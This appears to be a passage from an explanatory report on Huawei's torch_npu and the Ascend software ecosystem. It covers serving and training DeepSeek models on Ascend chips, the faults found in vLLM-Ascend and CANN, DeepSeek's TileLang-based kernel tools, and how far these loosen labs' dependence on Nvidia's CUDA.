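Most of the lost speed could therefore be recovered in software, but only by rewriting each program, which `torch.compile` does automatically on a GPU. The reported training times exclude the hours spent tuning. The method also needs a working, compiled GPU version as a reference, so a lab without access to Nvidia hardware could not use it in this form. All the tests ran on a single machine, so they may have missed communication problems that would appear when training across many machines.

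### Serving: two large DeepSeek models

Serving a trained model puts different demands on the software, because requests arrive at unpredictable times and vary in length. Many labs use the open-source serving engine vLLM, which runs on Ascend through another plug-in, vLLM-Ascend. The plug-in is built on torch_npu and replaces large parts of vLLM with its own code for model layers, attention and scheduling.

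Yu used torch_npu in July 2026 to run two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks. The 300 GB 8-bit version graded other models' answers to questions about values and safety. The 540 GB 16-bit version also accepted images.

Getting both to work took twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend's source code. Many of the faults appeared because the larger model had to use two kinds of parallelism at once. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips, but the model's attention design limited the split to eight chips. To use all 16, Yu also needed pipeline parallelism, which puts the earlier and later layers on separate groups of chips. vLLM-Ascend's code was based on a text-only setup that had never used more than one pipeline stage.

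Some of the resulting errors stopped the program at once, such as when chips looked for weights that belonged to layers on other chips. Another error was harder to find because the model kept running but produced corrupted output. The model carries several parallel streams of values from layer to layer, and the code merged them at the boundary between the two groups of chips, then made identical copies on the other side. Yu also found that a successful start was little evidence that the model would run correctly, because the warm-up used different code from real requests.

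These faults belong to different layers of the software:

| Problem | Layer | Yu's response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in loading, attention, image input and pipeline stages | vLLM-Ascend | Twelve patches |
| A feature that splits token data across chips clashes with image input | vLLM-Ascend | Switched off |
| A fused operation for routing tokens to experts lacks the token numbers it needs during memory profiling | vLLM-Ascend | Switched off for the image model |
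| Kernels try to reach memory addresses outside the allowed range | Probably CANN | Automatic restarts |
| Capturing many batch sizes as graphs can exhaust memory or hang | vLLM-Ascend's experimental graph mode, with CANN beneath it | Eager mode for the image model |
| Throughput falls when more than about four request streams run at once | Unclear: scheduler or CANN kernels | A limit on requests |

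None of the problems clearly originated in torch_npu. The memory faults reach the Python program through a torch_npu function that waits for the chip to finish and raises an error if it has failed. Because torch_npu issues work without waiting for each result, the operator that caused the fault may have run much earlier. Yu suspects rare errors in CANN's operator library, but a wrong index or size from vLLM-Ascend could cause the same symptom, and Yu could not isolate the cause. An external program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

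With these measures, the image model scored 48.0% on MMMU-Pro and 57.8% on MMMU, two tests made up of questions about images. These scores matched or exceeded the model's scores in its original framework, which is strong evidence that the repaired software no longer made large errors. Yu reports that the grading model also worked correctly but gives no comparable score for it.

The study had limits, most of which Yu acknowledges. It covered one machine and one series of vLLM-Ascend, version 0.13, and later versions may have fixed several of the faults. Yu chose models because they use the hardest parts of the software, so a simpler model would probably have needed fewer repairs. The study didn't include a matching GPU deployment, so it can't show how many problems the same models would have caused there. It is better evidence about vLLM-Ascend's untested combinations than about torch_npu's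 coverage of individual operators.

### Compiled mode since these tests

Yu's logs included a message that Inductor, the part of `torch.compile` that generates fused kernels, was "not supported" on the platform. Without it, vLLM-Ascend could only use ACL Graph, which replays existing kernels. This limit was specific to that serving setup. torch_npu's code for PyTorch 2.12 includes support for Inductor, and TrainBridge's agent could compile selected parts of a training program, though the whole of Record 50 would not compile.

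Huawei has since extended compiled mode. For release 26.1.0, Ascend lists support for compiling operators when every dimension of an input tensor can change. This matters most for serving, where the number of requests and the length of each one vary constantly. A compiler that needs fixed shapes has to build a kernel for each shape, pad the data to a standard size or fall back to eager mode.

Neither port tested this feature. Yu's study came out before the release, and Chen and colleagues used CANN 8.5.0, which is older than the 9.1.0 that Huawei pairs with torch_npu 2.12.0. Huawei's feature list gives no speed measurements or failure rates. Outside testing would be fairly simple, because Chen and colleagues have published an NPU version of the speed contest with a public leaderboard. Anyone with eight 910C chips could use it to check whether Record 50 now compiles end to end, and how far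 its time falls below 563 seconds without hand-tuning.

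## How far torch_npu loosens dependence on CUDA

ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* borrows an analyst's description of Nvidia's position as a "three-headed hydra" of hardware, networking and software, with CUDA at the centre of the software. torch_npu can help only with the software, and it helps much more with some parts than with others:

| What ties a lab to CUDA | What torch_npu does | What the lab still has to do |
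|---|---|---|
| Device calls in model code | Provides `npu` equivalents | Fix the few calls that behave differently |
| Communication libraries | Connects PyTorch to HCCL instead of NCCL | Retest and retune training across many chips |
| Hand-written CUDA kernels | Gives new kernels a way to run from PyTorch | Rewrite every kernel |
| Performance tuning and staff experience | Very little | Learn the chip, then tune each model again |

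Switching to HCCL is easy for a program that uses PyTorch's own functions for distributed training, but harder for one that calls NCCL directly. The Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 warns in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* that the two libraries differ in interface, speed and fault handling. A small mistake in adapting one operation can ruin a training run without any error message.

Good operator coverage lets a chip run a new model, but the model may be far too slow to use without kernels written for that chip. This happened with AMD's MI355X, despite its long-standing PyTorch support. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the MI355X when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the model, and each user got only one or two tokens per second. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than 100-fold in 26 days, mostly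 by replacing standard PyTorch code with specialised kernels.

### The cost of tuning: an Ascend training run

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes the continued training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. Starting from a published recipe, the team raised model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own calculations, from 11.67% to 34.22%. At the higher figure, the same training takes about a third of the time.

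In a profile of one training step, ordinary matrix multiplication was already efficient, with the cube units busy 85% to 95% of the time. The largest single item, at 16.9% of computing time, was the backward pass, or gradient computation, for DeepSeek's sparse attention, which uses only selected tokens. Its kernel spent most of that time moving data and calculating addresses. Operators other than matrix multiplication made up 91% of the 206,503 kernel launches and two thirds of computing time. One, which only converts numbers between formats, ran 40,063 times.

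The team rearranged how the model was split across chips, fused small operators and rewrote slow kernels in Ascend C. It used an AI agent for some of the kernel work, but found Ascend C harder for agents than CUDA. An Ascend C operator needs both a kernel and a CPU-side program to plan the work. Language models have also been trained on much more public CUDA code than Ascend code, so Nvidia's advantage in experience extends to AI programming tools.

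### Why Huawei supports PyTorch alongside MindSpore

Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, does the same job as PyTorch. A lab that switched to it would no longer depend on CUDA or PyTorch, but it would have to rewrite its models and replace or adapt the training and serving tools built around them. It would have to do this again whenever another lab published a useful model as PyTorch code.

That is probably the main reason Huawei supports PyTorch as well as MindSpore. With torch_npu, labs can use Ascend chips with code they already have, whereas moving to MindSpore means changing framework and chip at the same time. But supporting PyTorch gives Huawei less control, since PyTorch's release schedule and internal changes determine much of its work on torch_npu, while it can design MindSpore around its own chips.

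Training tools from other Chinese companies suggest that the PyTorch route is being used in practice. VeOmni, ByteDance's PyTorch training framework, has an installation option for Ascend, according to its *Installation with Ascend NPU (x86)*. Twinkle, from Alibaba's ModelScope community, requires torch_npu on these chips. Huawei's developers have also published CANN's *torchtitan-npu*, an Ascend extension for PyTorch's large-scale training system.

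The Shenzhen run almost certainly used torch_npu as well. Its profile shows long chains of operators produced by PyTorch's eager mode, which usually reach an Ascend chip through torch_npu. The evidence that Huawei used torch_npu to serve DeepSeek-V4 is less direct. The profile that Shan and colleagues examined includes operators called `MoeDistributeDispatchV2` and `MoeDistributeCombineV2`, which send tokens to a model's experts and collect the results. torch_npu has custom operators with nearly identical names. This suggests that Huawei used torch_npu, though other software can call the same CANN operators.

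Huawei gives a larger figure for adoption. In September 2026 Zhu Zhaosheng, who heads strategy and business development for its computing business, said developers had pre-trained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend. Zhu also called Ascend the only Chinese platform that supports pre-training. 财联社's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026) reports these claims but doesn't say how many of the models used torch_npu rather than MindSpore. It also gives no model sizes, so many could be small.

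### The opening of CANN's source

torch_npu's own code is open, and Ascend distributes it under a BSD licence, which lets anyone change and reuse it. But that licence doesn't cover CANN. Shan and colleagues date the opening of CANN's source to August 2025. They see it as an attempt to attract developers and weaken Nvidia's hold, especially in China, where US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's chips.

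Public source code could help with faults like the memory errors that Yu could not trace, because a lab can read the suspect kernel, add checks and fix it without waiting for Huawei. The lab still needs someone who understands Ascend's memory system, and open code does not make an Ascend kernel portable to other chips.

According to Huawei, CANN's open-source community has more than 5,200 active users a month, and developers from outside the company outnumber its own. 财联社 also quotes more than 30,000 lines of new code a day. The project seems busy by these measures, but a user who reports one bug may count the same as a lab that maintains a set of attention kernels. Lines of code are also a poor measure of quality, especially when AI can write many of them.

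### DeepSeek's tools for Ascend

DeepSeek has gone furthest in publishing its own software for Ascend. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of six tools that it already used on Nvidia chips. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, describes their functions:

| Tool | Function |
|---|---|
| TileLang | A language and compiler for writing kernels |
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication |
| DeepEP | Communication between large numbers of chips |
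| TileKernels | Routine vector calculations and memory operations |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention for long texts |
| DeepSelect | Selecting data efficiently |

DeepSeek said every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast implementation on Ascend. It also said the tools came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests, but it gave no figures. Huawei's engineers helped with the work, and the two companies are developing a 128-chip system based on the newer Ascend 950.

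TileLang began outside DeepSeek. Wang, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, designed it to separate what a kernel calculates from how the chip schedules the work (*TileLang*, 2025). A programmer writes short Python code that copies blocks of data, called tiles, into fast on-chip memory and calculates with them. The compiler decides how to divide the work among threads, arrange the data and overlap copying with arithmetic. Unlike Triton, a popular language for GPU kernels that hides most of these choices, TileLang lets an expert override the compiler.

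Their example multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices and shows why tiles help. Each entry of the result needs a row of 1,024 numbers and a column of 1,024. If the chip fetched these afresh for every entry, it would read

1,024² × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 billion numbers.

The TileLang program instead computes the result in 64 tiles of 128 × 128 entries. Each tile needs 128 rows and 128 columns, so the total is

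64 × 2 × 128 × 1,024 ≈ 16.8 million numbers.

That is 128 times fewer reads from slow memory. The rows and columns are too long to fit on the chip at once, so the program processes them in 32 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested TileLang on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, where it often matched the manufacturers' own libraries. TileLang's developers, tile-ai, announced a preview for Ascend on 29 September 2025, a year before DeepSeek's release. DeepSeek's version adds a high-level layer over Ascend C, so it still depends on Huawei's software. In *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, Uko (2026) also describes the tools as building on CANN.

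### Why DeepSeek writes its own kernels

Speed is the most obvious reason. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's design would have required hundreds of small ATen operators, but the engineers replaced most of them with fused kernels written in TileLang. The adapter's operators could still run such a model, but in long chains like those that slowed the Shenzhen run.

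A lab developing a new form of attention also can't wait for a chip maker to support it. Its researchers need to try many variants, most of which no manufacturer would ever add to a library.

DeepSeek also wants a token to produce exactly the same result whichever other requests the chip processes with it, which makes training problems easier to trace. Rounding can prevent this, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10<sup>8</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>8</sup> gives 0, while (10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) + 1 gives 1. Nvidia's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, can't guarantee identical results, so DeepSeek replaced it with DeepGEMM. Even a complete and fast set of operators from Huawei would therefore not necessarily satisfy a lab like DeepSeek.

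### Running a TileLang kernel from PyTorch

Such a lab can still use torch_npu for everything around the kernel. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration*, the documentation of an open compiler project for Ascend, gives an example that adds two vectors. In simplified form, with names changed, it looks like this:

```python
N, BLOCK = 4096, 1024

@T.prim_func
def add(a: T.Tensor((N,), "float32"),
        b: T.Tensor((N,), "float32"),
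        out: T.Tensor((N,), "float32")):
    with T.Kernel(N // BLOCK, is_npu=True) as (i, _):
        a_tile = T.alloc_ub((BLOCK,), "float32")   # on-chip memory
        b_tile = T.alloc_ub((BLOCK,), "float32")
        o_tile = T.alloc_ub((BLOCK,), "float32")
        T.copy(a[i * BLOCK], a_tile)               # fetch one piece
        T.copy(b[i * BLOCK], b_tile)
        T.npuir_add(a_tile, b_tile, o_tile)        # add on the vector unit
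        T.copy(o_tile, out[i * BLOCK])             # write it back

kernel = tilelang.compile(add, target="npuir")

x = torch.randn(N).npu()                           # torch_npu places the data
y = torch.randn(N).npu()
z = torch.zeros(N).npu()
kernel(x, y, z)                                    # run the new kernel
```

torch_npu reserves the memory and copies the data to the chip. The last line then calls the compiled kernel directly, without asking PyTorch's dispatcher to choose an operator. PyTorch's automatic differentiation therefore doesn't see the addition, so training with such a kernel requires a hand-written backward function, as torch_npu's custom operators do. It can also register the kernel as a PyTorch operator, as in the tanh example earlier.

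The example also casts doubt on 雷峰网's claim that one set of code can run on every chip. `alloc_ub` and `npuir_add` are specific to Ascend, while Wang and colleagues' GPU example reserves "shared" memory and registers instead. The DeepSeek route may need fewer such changes, but the company says that each operator has a "corresponding" Ascend implementation, which could mean a separate version. TileLang makes rewriting a kernel much easier, but rewriting is sometimes still necessary.

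### DeepSeek's remaining dependence on Nvidia

Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has served part of its public API on Huawei's Ascend chips since the day it released V4. CUDA and CANN were the only software stacks that ran V4 well that day, whereas only CUDA had run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models well on their release days.

For training, DeepSeek still relies mainly on Nvidia chips, according to 雷峰网. It has ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for $2.56 billion, mostly for serving models, with deliveries due to begin in the last quarter of 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that training on Huawei or other Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and "must succeed". The September release supplies many of the kernels this would require, but a full training run also has to stay stable for weeks across thousands of chips.

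### Is the Ascend ecosystem mature?

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that the companies complement each other because Huawei has chips and system software but no leading AI lab to prove them, while DeepSeek has demanding models but can't buy enough computing power. Day-one support for V4 and the six tools are good evidence for their view. Engineers from both companies can now adapt a new model to Ascend while they design it rather than afterwards.

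Outside teams have had less success with their ports. After tuning, Chen and colleagues' training programs still took twice as long on Ascend as on Nvidia GPUs, and Yu needed twelve patches to serve two models. The Shenzhen team used a public recipe and initially got less than 12% utilisation.

These findings mostly concern different situations:

| Evidence | Chip | Software tested or discussed | Who did the work |
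|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and Patel | Ascend 950PR | CANN and DeepSeek's tools | DeepSeek, with Huawei's help |
| Shan and colleagues | Ascend 950DT | Huawei's serving software for V4 | Huawei |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | Ascend 910C | PyTorch training and Ascend C kernels | A research institute |
| Chen and colleagues | Ascend 910C | torch_npu and CANN 8.5.0 | Outside researchers |
| Yu | Ascend 910 | vLLM-Ascend 0.13 | An outside researcher |

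The newer 950 may be easier to program. Nvidia's GPUs run many threads that each handle a small piece of data, whereas the 910C applies one instruction to a whole block of data. Shan and colleagues describe the 950 as supporting both styles, so CUDA kernels may need less redesign for it. The outside ports used older chips and provide no evidence of how much this helps.

There is still disagreement over what "mature" means. For DeepSeek, it can mean that skilled engineers can make the chip run fast with Huawei's support. Most labs would expect mature software to run an unfamiliar model well without that support, and the outside ports show that Ascend had not reached this standard on the 910 series. The evidence for the 950 comes mainly from Huawei, DeepSeek and analysts studying their work, so it is a weak guide to what a smaller lab would experience.

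Shan and Patel's forecast could also come true for other reasons. They expect political pressure for an all-Chinese system to push DeepSeek towards Huawei, and US export controls limit the lab's alternatives. A lab may accept slow or awkward software if it can't buy enough Nvidia chips. But Huawei has to make enough chips of its own, and 雷峰网 notes that the same controls restrict its production.

### Dependence on CANN instead of CUDA

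A lab that moves to Ascend may trade dependence on Nvidia's software for dependence on Huawei's. Huawei lists about 140 custom functions in torch_npu, and no other company's chips can run them unchanged. They include fused attention, operators for mixture-of-experts models and several functions that combine matrix multiplication with communication between chips.

Some of these would be easy to give up. `npu_silu`, for example, computes x/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which PyTorch already offers as an ordinary function. Others, such as `npu_alltoallv_gmm`, exchange tokens between chips and process them in the same operator. A programmer can reproduce the result with standard PyTorch operations, but the program will probably run more slowly. The dependence is therefore mostly a matter of speed, which is why labs use these operators. Triton also supports other chips, but the Shenzhen team rewrote working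 Triton kernels in Ascend C, which runs only on Ascend, because the Triton versions made poor use of the chip's memory.

PyTorch makes it easier to move off Ascend if a lab keeps its custom operators in a small part of its program. The rest can use standard operators, and the lab can keep a plain PyTorch version of each custom one for other chips. A lab that scatters `torch_npu` calls through its model code will have a much harder time switching. Because `torch_npu` is open source, a lab can also continue to maintain an operator that Huawei drops.

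Shared kernel languages offer more protection. AscendNPU IR lists four programming systems, including versions of Triton and TileLang, that can use its compiler to reach Ascend chips. The serving engine xLLM already has its own TileLang kernels for Ascend. 雷峰网 reports that separate projects are adapting TileLang to Chinese chips from MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon. DeepSeek presents TileLang as the basis for a software ecosystem that China can control. According to 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, its first aim was a simple, general language that could still reach the hardware's limits.

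For now, all these routes to Ascend depend on Huawei's compilers, drivers and chips. But a lab that maintains both Nvidia and Ascend versions of its kernels can move work between the two kinds of chip as prices and supplies change. It has to pay to tune its kernels for both, which DeepSeek can afford more easily than a small lab that relies on ready-made operators.
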